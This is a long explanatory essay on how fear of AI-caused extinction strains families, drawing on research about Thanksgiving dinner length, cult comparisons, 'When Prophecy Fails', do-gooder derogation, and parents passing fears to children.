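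Deciding whether to have children is harder still, because the disagreement may not be about probabilities. Mowshowitz is firmly in favour of having them. He thinks that children make the world better even if it then ends, and he would much rather exist for a short time than never exist. Someone could accept his estimate of the risk and still think it wrong to have a child who might not grow up. The reader who told the poster to separate fears from values gave good advice, but a couple who followed it might find that they shared the fear and disagreed about values. They also can't easily compromise, as they could with a pension by paying in half as much now and making it up later. If they keep putting off the decision, they may become too old to have children.

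Relatives sometimes test a person's sincerity by asking why they still pay into a pension if they really believe AI could end the world. The person can then look insincere for saving or mad for stopping. Mowshowitz thinks that satisfying people who ask why you haven't burned your bridges is a particularly bad reason to burn them. Someone can consistently save for old age while being very worried that the world might end soon, so the test would be fair only for a person who was certain of it.

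He also warns that it is hard to admit a mistake when its consequences are dire. In a marriage, that could make a quarrel last longer. A man who has spent the couple's savings on the assumption that they won't need them has a reason not to change his mind about AI, because he would then have to admit the mistake to his wife.

When an adult stops saving for retirement, who else is affected depends on whose money it is. One of the people quoted above had played down the subject with their parents, expecting them to call it insane. That may be prudent, and a single person's pension is mostly their own business, but a married person who stops paying in also puts their spouse's retirement at risk without the spouse's agreement.

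### How much does disagreement shorten Thanksgiving dinner?

Nobody has measured what quarrels about AI do to families over time. The closest large body of data is about politics, and much of the discussion concerns Thanksgiving dinner. Chen and Rohla (2018), in *The Effect of Partisanship and Political Advertising on Close Family Ties*, estimated that political differences shortened these dinners by 30 to 50 minutes in 2016, up to about a fifth of the 257-minute average.

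Chen and Rohla used location data from the smartphones of more than 10 million Americans. They worked out where each person lived from where the phone was at night, then looked at where it went on Thanksgiving afternoon and how long it stayed. They didn't know how anybody had voted, so they used the results from each person's home precinct, a small voting district, to calculate the probability that a guest and a host had voted for different candidates. To rule out other explanations, such as distance or income, they compared guests who lived near each other and travelled to the same area.

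*Are politically diverse Thanksgiving dinners shorter than politically uniform ones?* (Frimer and Skitka, 2020) gives an example of how to estimate the chance that a guest and host vote for different parties. Joe lives in a part of Austin, Texas, where 77% of the two-party vote was Democratic, and he drives to dinner in a suburb where 45% was. The chance that he votes Democratic and his host Republican is 0.77 × 0.55, and the chance of the reverse is 0.23 × 0.45, so the chance that they vote differently is about 0.53. For Joe's neighbour Alice, who goes to dinner in a more Democratic area, it is 0.33.

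Frimer and Skitka had earlier used Chen and Rohla's results to estimate a reduction of only 4 to 11 minutes. Chen and Rohla's figure is the difference between a dinner with a score of 0, where guest and host certainly voted the same way, and one with a score of 1, where they certainly didn't. Hardly any real dinners scored close to 0 or 1. The average was 0.44, and about two thirds fell between 0.34 and 0.54. Frimer and Skitka compared dinners at those two points, which are 0.2 apart rather than 1, so they got a fifth of the effect. Chen and Rohla's estimates ran from 22 to 56 minutes, depending on how closely they matched the guests, and a fifth of those is roughly 4 and 11.

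Which figure is better depends on the question. Chen and Rohla defended theirs by arguing that two people either voted for the same candidate or didn't, so a real pair is always at 0 or 1, even if the researchers can't tell which. Frimer and Skitka objected that about seven people attend an average Thanksgiving dinner and many Americans don't vote, so most dinners are mixed to some degree. A daughter who fears extinction and a father who thinks it is nonsense definitely disagree, so the larger figure is probably the better comparison for them. But that figure is only as reliable as the assumption that people vote like their neighbours, and phone data can't show whether the guest and host discussed politics at all.

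Frimer and Skitka then surveyed 579 Americans after Thanksgiving 2018 and 1,146 after Thanksgiving 2019, asking when they had arrived and left, who was there and what each person thought about politics. Across both years, the more politically mixed dinners were 11 minutes shorter, but the uncertainty was large enough that they might not have been shorter at all. When the researchers adjusted for factors such as starting time and number of guests, the difference was 24 minutes, or about 6% of the dinner, with a margin running from 9 to 39 minutes.

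Even this range is probably too narrow. The combined analysis has 4,013 observations from only 1,725 people. The 2019 surveys measured political difference in three ways, and the analysis seems to count each of those dinners three times, once per measure, which would make the result look more certain than it is. Frimer and Skitka were cautious anyway, giving odds of only 65 to 35 that political difference shortened dinners at all.

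They also expected mixed dinners to suffer most when people talked about politics, but found no good evidence of this. Politics came up less than food, family, work or sport, and people mostly described the atmosphere as pleasant. This is mildly encouraging for someone who wonders whether mentioning AI will ruin the meal. However, families choose what to talk about, and those that discuss politics at Thanksgiving may be the ones that can do it without a fight.

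Publicity may make things worse. Chen and Rohla found that mixed dinners were shorter by about another 2.6 minutes for every thousand political television advertisements aired in the guest's area. In Orlando, Florida, which had more than 26,000, the difference was over an hour. The 2016 advertisements had no such link with dinners in 2015, before they aired. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *Thanksgiving Dinner May End Sooner If Guests Pass the Gravy* objected that a presidential election year differs from other years in many ways, and Chen and Rohla accepted that they would need data from later elections to be sure. If they are right, weeks of headlines about AI killing everyone could have a similar effect on a family that already disagrees about it, but nobody has tested this.

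### From an early exit to a lasting break

Leaving half an hour early is milder than estrangement. Among people who travelled in both 2015 and 2016, Chen and Rohla found no sign that they switched to hosts who were more likely to share their politics. They seem to have visited the same relatives for less time. But fewer people travelled in 2016. Of those who were at home on Thanksgiving morning in both years, 56% went out to dinner in 2015 and 52% in 2016, and the drop was larger in Democratic areas. Some who stayed home may have been avoiding a relative, but phone location data don't show people's reasons.

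Studies of dinners also miss the worst cases, because a brother and sister who no longer speak don't have Thanksgiving together and so never appear in the comparison. Chen and Rohla compared some of the same travellers in 2015 and 2016 but didn't follow them any further, so their results can't show whether someone who left early in 2016 was staying longer again by 2018.

Disagreements about AI may do less lasting damage than disagreements about party politics. Many Americans see their party as part of who they are and dislike the other side as people. Fear of AI extinction doesn't yet divide families along party lines, and in September 2026 politicians in both parties were alarmed about the risk. A father who votes differently from his children has probably done so for decades, but his opinion about superintelligence may be a few weeks old, and he can change it without siding with a party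 he dislikes.

On the other hand, once an election is decided, the advertisements stop and the family gets a rest from politics until the next campaign. An argument about AI has no date on which it will be settled. If a sister says there is a 10% chance of extinction by 2036 and everyone is still alive then, she won't have been proved wrong, because she also said there was a 90% chance of survival. Her brother will still feel that he was right all along, so the argument can continue.

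Fear of AI extinction will remind some relatives of QAnon, the conspiracy theory that a secret group of powerful child abusers runs the world and that Donald Trump was fighting them. The two can look alike to a family. In either case, a son spends his evenings reading online, picks up new vocabulary and expects an enormous upheaval that the rest of the family can't see coming. His parents may feel that they are losing him, whether or not the danger is real.

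The comparison with QAnon fails because the evidence is different. QAnon's followers predicted mass arrests that never came, and they had to distrust almost every ordinary source of information to keep believing. The son who worries about AI may be badly wrong, but he is on one side of a dispute among experts. Parents who try to rescue him from a delusion would be assuming they know which side is right.

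QAnon followers also believe that particular people are committing terrible crimes, so a relative who defends those people can start to seem like an accomplice. Someone can fear AI extinction without thinking that anybody is evil, since in the usual argument the engineers want good results and fail to get them. That should make it easier to stay on good terms with a sceptical mother. It may not help a man who believes that his sister's work at an AI company could kill his children.

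## Why can the speaker seem like a zealot or a member of a cult?

A mother whose son fears that AI could cause human extinction may wonder whether he has joined a cult. She might mean that his belief sounds like an apocalyptic religion, that he preaches it like a missionary, or that his new friends are controlling him. Any of these can be true without the others. Someone can come to this fear alone, by reading books, and never mention it to anybody. A group with ordinary beliefs, such as that its diet is healthy, can also control its members' lives.

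### The resemblance to religion

One reader who replied to Häggström's post about his friends takes the risk seriously but described the resemblance more fully than many critics do. The worried person is concerned for every human being on earth. The danger comes from something immensely powerful that doesn't exist yet, so nobody can observe it, and the remedy seems to require converting everyone. The belief can also override a person's other values, since hardly anything matters as much as whether everybody dies. People who share it have central texts, institutions, and gatherings that openly stand in for traditional holidays. The reader wished the comparison didn't fit, but thought it helped explain why the subject puts off so many people who aren't religious.

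The philosopher Émile P. Torres grew up evangelical, left the faith, and then took up transhumanism, the movement to overcome the limits of body and mind through technology. In Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Torres describes transhumanism and several related Silicon Valley movements as one "secular religion". Torres compares the singularity, when AI overtakes human intelligence, to the Rapture, an AI catastrophe to the Last Judgement, and the hopes of people who arrange to have their bodies frozen to a belief in resurrection. Torres places many people who fear AI extinction in the same faith as those who want to build AI as fast as possible, because both groups hope for a superintelligent future and disagree mainly about whether the world is ready for it.

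But Torres thinks the danger is real. Torres told the news service that even the best outcome of the race to build human-level AI is one in which our species is "sidelined, marginalized, disempowered and eliminated". A father who quotes Torres to show that his daughter has joined a religion is quoting someone who shares her fear.

Torres's own history of the idea of human extinction also weakens the comparison. Torres (2026) writes in *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* that Christianity made human extinction almost unthinkable in the West for centuries, because people believed that their immortal souls would live on with God after the world ended. Europeans began to take extinction seriously only in the 19th century, as Christianity retreated and physicists realized that the Earth would one day become uninhabitable. So Christians who expect the apocalypse also expect humanity to survive it,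 whereas the extinction that people fear from AI would leave no survivors. The religious comparison better fits people who hope that AI will bring paradise and immortality.

Other scholars think Torres lumps together people with little in common. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, calls the TESCREAL label "highly polemical". Ozy Brennan, who criticised it at length in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, belongs to the rationalists, a community that formed around Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on clear thinking and worried about AI long before most people had heard of the problem. Brennan points out that the investor Marc Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many rationalists expect it either to kill everyone or to make them immortal. Brennan considers that an important disagreement.

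Hamiel (2026), who writes about the risks of new technology, made a blunter criticism in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He calls Coxon's claim "absolutely preposterous". He thinks people believe such things because films have made the story familiar, because they live in bubbles that keep repeating it, and because frightening posts bring attention. His better argument is that the people who warn of extinction never give specifics. He advises asking them exactly how it would happen, and he dismisses the answer that a superintelligence will "figure it out" as magic rather than technology.

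It is a fair question, and a relative can ask it without knowing anything about AI. The usual reply is that a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing which moves will beat them. The comparison holds only if the AI is as far ahead of people as the champion is of the beginner, which Hamiel regards as speculation. But "never" is too strong. Hamiel himself cites a report from the research organisation RAND that worked through particular scenarios. RAND could not show that AI would definitely threaten humanity with extinction in any of them, but could not rule it out either. Hamiel concludes that the chance is minuscule, though the sentence he quotes gives no estimate.

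His remarks about films and bubbles are meant to explain why people fear AI, and the other side has explanations for why people dismiss that fear. PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI, argues in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people call the worry a cult because a cult is less frightening than a real danger. Both explanations may be right about some people. A wife may fear AI partly because of the films she has watched, and her husband may dismiss it because he hates thinking about death, but neither learns anything about AI from these explanations.

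PauseAI also rejects the comparison to a cult, arguing that people who warn about AI have no single leader, rituals or dogma. The gatherings that Häggström's reader mentioned suggest that some of them do have something like rituals, though PauseAI is describing a much larger and more varied group.

A stronger reply is that some of the worried people are well respected in AI. In 2023 many leading AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, reprinted in Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, which begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority." Yoshua Bengio came to the worry late and against his own interest. He told an interviewer that it is very hard for a person's ego to accept that decades of work might be dangerous to humanity, and that he hadn't wanted to think about it too much. Experts are divided, so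 this doesn't prove Bengio right, but a son can share his worry without leaving mainstream science.

The speaker can also seem like a zealot because so many people have wrongly predicted the end of the world. An essay from the Social Science Research Council cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted apocalypses, and concludes that the warnings about AI are mainly interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". A relative who knows nothing else about AI can reasonably start out doubtful because of that record. But many of those predictions were based on scripture or revelation, and their failure is weak evidence against an argument based on how engineers train machines. The list also could never include a correct prediction of extinction, because nobody would be left to add it. And a warning can sound like a prophecy even when the danger is real. Cold War campaigners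 against nuclear weapons were warning about missiles that existed, and they too spoke of a final catastrophe and called on the world to change its ways.

### When the world doesn't end

Some relatives will expect that no evidence could change the believer's mind. This idea owes a lot to *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. They and several paid observers secretly joined a group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. According to the book, the group had hardly tried to win converts before that date, but when neither the flood nor the saucers arrived, its members believed more firmly than ever and began to recruit. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding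 a belief that clashes with the facts. He thought people could ease that discomfort by persuading others to share the belief.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) compared the book with the researchers' own notes, which an archive had recently unsealed, and with UFO magazines of the time. He found almost the opposite of what the book reported. Martin's follower Charles Laughead, a doctor, had been publicising the prophecy for months, and one magazine printed it in September. Before the predicted date, members tried hard to persuade five visiting boys, telling them that only 144,000 people would be saved. The group broke up soon after the date passed. Martin told a magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically.

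The researchers had also interfered. The group considered Riecken spiritually important and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to come, he openly doubted Martin's first explanation, walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts were gone. Martin cheered up at once and wrote a message saying that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Her eagerness to share it with reporters became the book's main evidence.

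Kelly concludes that every major claim in the book is false. Aaron Gulyas, a historian of UFO beliefs, is less certain. He told The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that the focus on recruiting was narrow, and that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs in general. Kelly accepts that they still believed in aliens but doesn't count this, because the belief that had failed was the prophecy. Both accounts can be true, since people can give up a predicted date and keep the outlook that produced it. Later researchers who studied a Pentecostal group, a Baha'i group and the Jehovah's Witnesses didn't find the burst of recruiting that Festinger had predicted either, and among the Witnesses recruiting fell.

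If a brother is convinced that AI will kill everyone by 2030 and it doesn't happen, his family has no good reason to expect him to try harder to convince others. He might change his mind, or he might drop the date and stay worried.

### Preaching

Regardless of what the belief is like, the speaker may behave like a missionary, bringing up AI at every meal and treating each conversation as a chance to win somebody over. The reader who compared AI risk with evangelism asked how people treat an evangelist who takes every opportunity to convert them. They are kind but don't take the religion seriously, and after a while they become less kind.

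The speaker can answer that anyone who thought the house was on fire would wake the family. That is a good reason to tell them about the danger, and perhaps to tell them again when something changes. But by the tenth time they have all heard it, and repeating it no longer warns them of anything.

Experiments suggest that people are less willing to support a cause when its advocate seems zealous. *The Ironic Impact of Activists* (2013), by Nadia Bashir and four colleagues, describes three pilot studies and five main studies. As Jarrett (2014) reports in *Activists have an image problem, say social psychologists*, the Canadian students and Americans recruited online for the pilots tended to picture feminists and environmentalists as militant and eccentric. In one main study, students read about a feminist who either went to rallies or held social events to raise money. They then all read the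 same article about the obstacles women face, supposedly written by her. Students who thought the rally-goer had written it rated her as more militant and eccentric, and they were less inclined to do anything for women's rights themselves.

A similar study of 140 Americans, about an environmentalist, had much the same result. It suggested another reason for the reaction, that people didn't want to be associated with a man like him. But according to the Sightline Institute (2013), participants in the pilots could imagine being friends with activists who used "nonabrasive and mainstream methods". These studies recorded what people said they intended to do just after reading about a stranger, which may not predict what they later did.

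People may also dislike someone whose moral stance makes them feel judged, which psychologists call do-gooder derogation. In *Do-Gooder Derogation*, Minson and Monin (2011) asked 47 students who ate meat to write down three words that came to mind about vegetarians. Nearly half wrote at least one negative word, such as "self-righteous", "annoying" or "crazy". On a seven-point scale, the students rated vegetarians about 0.3 points more moral than meat-eaters, but they expected vegetarians to see a gap of 2.9 points. The larger the gap a student expected, the more negative the words were (the correlation between expected gap and how positive the words were was −0.52).

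That could mean that people who already dislike vegetarians imagine them as smug. To check, Minson and Monin asked 255 other meat-eating students the same questions in two different orders. Some thought about how vegetarians would judge them before rating vegetarians, and the rest gave their ratings first. Those who had already thought about being judged gave slightly worse ratings (3.79 compared with 3.62 on a seven-point scale where higher is worse), even though no vegetarian had spoken to them. They also supported eating meat a little less than the others did (4.92 compared with 5.15). That may be due to chance, but if it is real, people can dislike a messenger and still be influenced by the message.

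Attempts to repeat this kind of research have had mixed results. There seems to be no direct replication of the vegetarian experiments. In an earlier study, from 2008, by Monin and two colleagues, people who had accused a Black suspect in a made-up burglary disliked somebody who refused to do so. FORRT's *The rejection of moral rebels*, an entry in a database of replications, records two failed attempts to repeat that study. Leach and Dhont's *Non-Speciesist Language Conveys Moral Commitments to Animals and Evokes Do-Gooder Derogation* is more encouraging for the theory. Among the 1,409 British adults in its three studies, meat-eaters were less keen to get to know a person who called an animal "someone" instead of "something", and so were some vegetarians. The effect is probably real for meat, but nobody has tested it on fears about AI.

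It is also unclear how much of this applies to families. A mother who hears the words "AI activist" may picture someone militant, but she has known her son for thirty years and doesn't need to rely on the stereotype. She may know that he is careful and rarely exaggerates, or remember that he was just as certain about cryptocurrency. Her history with him will probably affect her more than anything in Bashir's experiments.

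It is also easier to see what a vegetarian objects to, because the meat is on the plate. A retired father who has nothing to do with AI isn't doing anything his daughter objects to, unless she blames him for not worrying. A brother who works at an AI company may feel accused before she says anything. He may overestimate how harshly she judges him. According to *Why We Hate Moral Crusaders* (Pollock, 2011), vegetarians are not nearly as judgmental as meat-eaters suppose.

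The reasons the speaker gives could also matter. *Derogation of Morally-Motivated Minorities* (Judge, Fernando and Tan, 2019) found that people expected more reproach from a vegan who spoke of moral duty than from one who spoke of consequences. By analogy, "it's wrong to work there" would feel more like a reproach than "I'm frightened of what happens if this goes badly".

The speaker can be unfair too. A study by Kutlaca and her team found that activists tend to see people who don't join them as selfish and distant. Kutlaca told PsyPost (2020) that this makes a successful conversation less likely. Her team had not studied face-to-face conversations, though, and she thought that in person both sides might come to understand each other's motives better.

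### Control by a group

The most serious worry is that other people now control the speaker. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. According to Religion News Service, the 20-year-old suspect had spent time on an anti-AI chat server and feared human extinction, and his parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Andreessen blamed the "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult". People who work on AI safety, including Yudkowsky, overwhelmingly condemned the attack. One case can't show how often fear of AI leads to violence, but parents are likely to remember it.

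People often judge whether a group is a cult using the BITE model, devised by Steven Hassan, an American counsellor and former member of the Unification Church. The letters stand for behaviour, information, thought and emotion. A group controls behaviour by deciding where its members live, how they spend their money or how much they sleep. It controls information by keeping them away from critics and former members. It controls thought by teaching them to treat doubt as a failing, and emotion by making them feel guilty or afraid to leave. One person who replied to the forum poster with the unworried partner recommended the model as a check on the poster's own plans.

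The model is popular with former members of such groups, but its scholarly standing is weak. Much of the research supporting it is Hassan's own. It lists many practices, but there is no agreed number that makes a group a cult, and an army or a strict boarding school would match plenty of them. Many scholars of new religions also reject the idea of mind control behind it, partly because most people who come across these groups never join, and many who do join later leave without help. The model may still be useful as a list of things to ask about, but it can't determine whether a group is a cult. It also doesn't apply to someone who belongs to no group.

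Better evidence comes from inside the rationalist community. Brennan's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) draws on interviews with ten people connected with or close to groups that had gone badly wrong. Some were Brennan's exes and friends, which probably made them franker but Brennan less detached. Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small groups with very strange beliefs in a community that otherwise works well. One, the Zizians, is connected with six violent deaths. At another, Leverage Research, some members came to believe in demons, and people had to work around those beliefs even when deciding whose turn it was to get groceries.

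Most of the people Brennan interviewed said that the beliefs themselves had done the most harm, whereas academics often treat a cult's beliefs as an excuse for the control its leaders want. Fear of AI extinction had played a part. If humanity is about to die, being a nurse or a novelist can seem pointless, yet many people don't have the skills to work on AI safety. Some of them join any project that seems to offer a way to help, and an unlucky few end up in a group that mistreats them.

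The same belief also helped people. Mike Blume was depressed, lonely and unemployed when he moved into a rationalist group house. In the mornings he told himself that the whole future depended on him getting out of bed and learning to program. He now works as a programmer and gives money to AI safety and global health. Brennan noticed that the healthier groups spent their time on things like this, where people could see whether they were succeeding, while the unhealthy ones had very long conversations about psychology and each other.

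Critics sometimes treat the whole community as Yudkowsky's cult. Truthdig's *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’* says he has a "cult-like following" in the San Francisco area. Brennan agrees that his essays can attract people who want an authority to tell them what to do, but says he shows little interest in being one and surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. The community presumably doesn't control its members' thoughts, since Brennan told Religion News Service about regularly going to parties where half the guests think the other half are driving humanity extinct.

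### What a family can look for

In December 1954, Charles Laughead's sister feared that he and his wife were too obsessed with flying saucers to look after their children, and she asked for a social worker to check. She didn't have to prove that there would be no flood, because a visit could have shown whether the children were being looked after. But when a psychologist came to the house, one of Festinger's undercover observers met her and told her to stop investigating.

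A family worried about someone's fear of AI can ask similar questions, and the answers matter even if the fear turns out to be justified. Does he still see friends who think he is wrong? Does one group provide his job, home, therapy and whole social life, so that he would lose them all by leaving? Does he have to keep its work secret? Do its members spend hours at a time in tense discussions of each other's feelings? Brennan is especially wary of long, abstract arguments which conclude that nothing else matters or that hurting someone is all right.

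Another bad sign is affection that depends on agreement. A man tells his girlfriend that he can't love someone who doesn't see the danger, or a group drops a member for having doubts. Parents do the same when they won't have their daughter home until she gives up her ideas about AI. They may believe they are rescuing her, but if her group really is harmful, they are leaving her with nobody else to turn to.

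Brennan recommends that friends of someone whose group is going wrong stay in touch and have normal conversations with them, without attacking the group or making them defend it. Members of Leverage had to justify themselves so often at parties that they went to fewer and lost touch with people outside the group. One of Brennan's sources, who has known members of many such groups, thinks a major difference between those who come out well and those who come out badly is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. Doing either is easier for someone who knows they can still go home to their family.

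## Do frightened parents pass their fear to their children?

Parents like Molly Kinder, who read the warnings of September 2026 just after leaving her children at school, still have to care for their children while frightened. Some will say nothing about their fear at home, but that may not protect a child completely. Children learn fear from a parent's face as well as from words, and they may also inherit a tendency to be anxious.

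Anxiety runs in families. *The Role of Parental Verbal Threat Information in Children's Fear Acquisition* (Nimphy, Mitrou and colleagues, 2024) reports that children whose parents have had an anxiety disorder are two to three times as likely as other children to develop one. But a mother can be very worried about AI without having a disorder, and the figure doesn't explain how anxiety passes from parent to child. A boy with a nervous father has half his father's genes, has watched him worry for years and has heard all his warnings. Any of these could make the boy anxious too.

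### Genes or upbringing?

Twin studies suggest that genes account for roughly 30 to 50% of the differences between people in anxiety, according to *Parent to Offspring Fear Transmission via Modeling in Early Life* (Nimphy, Venetikidi and colleagues, 2023). In a 2015 study of nearly 900 pairs of adult Swedish twins who had teenage children, the psychologist Thalia Eley and her colleagues tested whether anxious parents pass on their anxiety mainly through their genes.

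Identical twins have the same genes, so the daughter of one is as closely related to her aunt as to her mother, but she grows up with only her mother. If her anxiety came from her mother's genes, she should resemble both women about equally in how anxious she is, but if it came from living with an anxious mother, she should resemble her mother more. Eley's team also studied fraternal twins, whose children share fewer genes with the aunt, and compared the two kinds of family to estimate each influence separately.

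The researchers found that anxiety passed from parent to child through the home, but they found no significant sign that it passed through genes. The twin studies can still be right that genes affect anxiety, because the genes that make someone anxious at 15 may not be the ones that matter at 45. Genes could therefore affect both generations without making parents and children alike in how anxious they are.

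Eley's team measured general anxiety rather than specific fears, and their method could not identify what the anxious parents were doing. Some of the influence may also run from child to parent, since having an anxious teenager makes many parents anxious. Still, the result is fairly good news for frightened parents, because they can change how they behave at home but not the genes they passed on.

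### Watching a frightened adult

Babies start looking to their parents for guidance about unfamiliar things at around 10 to 14 months. In a 1985 experiment, James Sorce and his colleagues put one-year-olds on a glass-topped table with what looked like a drop halfway across. Each baby's mother stood at the far side. Fourteen of 19 babies crossed when their mothers looked happy, and none of 17 crossed when their mothers looked afraid.

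Nimphy and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of children up to two and a half years old, most of which involved a strange toy or an unfamiliar adult. When they combined the studies that had usable figures, they found that a parent's fear made infants more afraid (an effect size of 0.39) and more inclined to keep away (0.46). The first figure means that the average infant with a frightened parent was more afraid than about 65% of the comparison group. The effect is real but modest, and many of the individual studies didn't find it.

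Part of the gap between the groups may also come from smiles reassuring infants in the comparison group, since their parents looked positive rather than neutral in 21 of the 23 studies. In most of the studies, the frightened parents also spoke, saying things like "this is scary, right?", and babies can hear the tone even if they don't know the words.

These infants all had something in front of them to fear. A toddler who sees his father look frightened at his phone can't learn to fear superintelligence from that, and at most might become wary of the phone. An older child might notice that his father is tense but could easily guess the wrong reason, since money, illness and divorce are more familiar reasons for a parent to be upset than AI.

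### Being told that something is dangerous

A child needs to hear about AI extinction to fear it. Psychologists call this route to fear verbal threat information. In an experiment published in 2003, Andy Field and a colleague tried to create small fears this way. They told British children aged six to nine about Australian marsupials the children had never heard of, such as the quoll and the cuscus. The children heard nasty things about one animal, nice things about another and nothing about a third. Afterwards they were more afraid of the first, and slower to put a hand into a box they thought contained it. In later studies, some effects of this kind lasted as long as six months.

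Peter Muris and his colleagues then gave the parents of 88 children aged 8 to 13 a description of an unfamiliar animal and asked them to tell their child what might happen if the child met it. The description was threatening for some parents, pleasant for others and ambiguous for the rest. Children whose parents had read the threatening version became more afraid. Among parents given the ambiguous version, the more anxious ones told more frightening stories.

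The ambiguous version matters most for AI because the expert evidence on extinction is ambiguous too. A calm father and an anxious one could both read Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of the risk and, without lying, describe it differently at dinner, the first saying that some scientists are worried and others aren't, and the second that one of the cleverest people in the world thinks we might all die.

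Nimphy and colleagues combined 17 samples of children whose parents had told them, or tended to tell them, that something was dangerous. The effect size was 1.01, so the average child who had heard such a warning was more afraid than about 84% of those who hadn't. The effect was larger in experiments (1.26) than in studies of what parents say in ordinary life (0.70), where the researchers had less control over other influences. Both figures are well above the effect of a frightened parent on infants, though several of these studies combined words with anxious behaviour.

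The researchers had expected some children to be more susceptible than others, particularly younger ones, anxious ones and those with anxious parents. On average, they found no difference for any of these groups. But the comparisons for anxious children and anxious parents each used only four studies, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference there.

A bigger problem is that most of the researchers measured fear with questionnaires. An adult told the child that an animal was dangerous, and a little later another adult asked the child whether it was dangerous. Some children may simply have been repeating what they had just learned. In one experiment with 68 children aged about five, parents said frightening things about a stranger. The children reported more fear afterwards, but their heart rates didn't rise and they didn't act more afraid when they met the stranger.

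In another experiment, frightening words from parents made children of about four to seven more afraid of snakes and spiders, but not of lizards and turtles. Warnings may work better when their subject already seems a bit sinister. It is hard to say whether AI does, because a child who has seen films about killer robots might find the warning easy to believe, while one who uses a chatbot for spelling homework might find it silly.

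The animals were also harmless, so a child who feared the cuscus could put a hand in the box and find that nothing happened. A child who fears AI extinction can't test the fear that way. Each ordinary day offers some reassurance, but worried adults say the danger is a few years away.

### A threat that was real

Covid-19 is a better comparison to AI than a marsupial is, because it was dangerous and invisible, everyone had heard of it, and parents had to say something about it. *Covid-19 is dangerous*, a Dutch study of 195 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18, measured the links between how frightened parents were, what they said and how frightened the children were. The more a parent feared the virus, the more the child heard about its dangers (a coefficient of 0.58, where 0 would mean no link). The more a child heard about the dangers, the more afraid the child was (0.29).

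But the parent's fear and the child's fear were also linked by another 0.29 that didn't depend on how often the parent had said threatening things. By these figures, what parents said accounted for a little over a third of the connection. The rest could come from children seeing their parents look worried or disinfect the shopping, or from parent and child living in the same town and having the same elderly relatives. If fear of AI works in a similar way, a parent who never mentions it might pass on less of it, but would probably still pass on some.

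The study can't show that the parents' words caused the children's fear. The fear may have come first, because a frightened 12-year-old asks more questions and the honest answers to some of them are frightening.

Teaching a child to fear something can protect them if they can act on the fear. Parents teach children to fear traffic and hot stoves so that they keep away from them, and parents who warned their children about Covid had a good reason, because the children could wash their hands. But a seven-year-old can't do anything to avoid AI extinction, so even if the danger is real, fearing it doesn't make the child any safer.

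### Two studies of climate worry

Climate change resembles AI even more closely, because its worst effects are still to come and one family can do little about it. Two recent studies of parents and children seem to conflict on whether worry spreads.

*The ClimaQ Study* (Magklara, Kapsimalli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 186 Greek parents, recruited through social media, who had children aged 10 to 18. A third of the parents were worried "very much" about the climate, but the parents thought only 7.5% of the children were. Children of very worried parents had 7.80 times the odds of being worried themselves, compared with children of parents who were worried fairly little or less, after adjusting for factors such as the child's age, the kind of school and the parent's other feelings about the climate.

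The figure of 7.80 is a ratio of odds, so it does not mean "nearly eight times as likely". Odds compare the number of children who are worried with the number who aren't. Suppose 20% of the children of less worried parents are worried themselves. That is 20 worried children for every 80 others, or odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 7.80 gives odds of 1.95, or 195 worried children for every 100 others, which is about 66%. On this assumption, the children of very worried parents would be a little over three times as likely to worry.

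The true figure could be very different. The 95% interval around the odds ratio ran from 1.71 to 35.62. With the same starting point of 20%, the share of very worried parents' children who were worried too could be anywhere from about 30%, which would be a fairly small difference between families, to about 90%, which would be nearly every child. The interval is so wide partly because only 43 parents were in the less worried group.

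Another weakness is that Magklara and colleagues questioned only parents, each of whom answered for both themselves and their child. The researchers acknowledge that parents' own feelings may have influenced their answers. For example, a mother who lies awake worrying about forest fires may see the same worry in a son who is quiet for some other reason.

The survey also found that children who talked about the climate at home had much higher odds of being worried (6.16) and angry (15.63). This is weak evidence that families should stop talking, because worried children have more to say, and a parent may only find out that a child is worried if the child says so. The survey would probably have recorded a child who worried in silence as neither worried nor talking, which would create the link even if talking had no effect.

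For *How children make sense of climate change*, Léger-Goodes, Malboeuf-Hurtubise and colleagues (2023) interviewed 15 children aged 8 to 12 in Quebec, each alone in a room at home, and gave questionnaires to the 12 parents. Each interview began with a drawing the child had made of the Earth as it would be when they grew up. Some children were afraid, sad or angry about climate change and others had no particular feelings, whether their parents worried a lot or only a little. The researchers saw no clear sign that parents passed their worry to their children.

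Fifteen children are far too few to rule out that parents pass on their fear, as the researchers point out. The parents also didn't differ much. All of them cared about the climate, and even the least worried scored 2.4 on a five-point scale. The effect could be quite strong in general and still not show up among these 12 families.

A detail from Quebec casts doubt on the Greek result, however. The very worried parents all correctly believed that their children were concerned, but a few of the less worried parents wrongly believed that theirs weren't. If Greek parents made the same mistake, the survey would have counted some worried children of calm parents as calm, and the odds ratio would be too high.

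Given the experiments, parents' worry probably has some effect, but neither study gives a useful estimate of its size. In the Quebec interviews, all 15 children had heard about climate change at school, but only five mentioned hearing about it from their parents. Some had picked up stranger ideas, including that the sun was moving closer to the Earth. One ten-year-old was already wondering whether to have children.

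### Going over it together

Teenagers are old enough for a parent to confide in, which brings a different risk, co-rumination, or repeatedly talking over worries together. A mother might start by answering her daughter's question about AI and end up talking with her about it every evening. Among friends, co-rumination is associated with both closeness and distress, and the same seems true of parents and adolescents.

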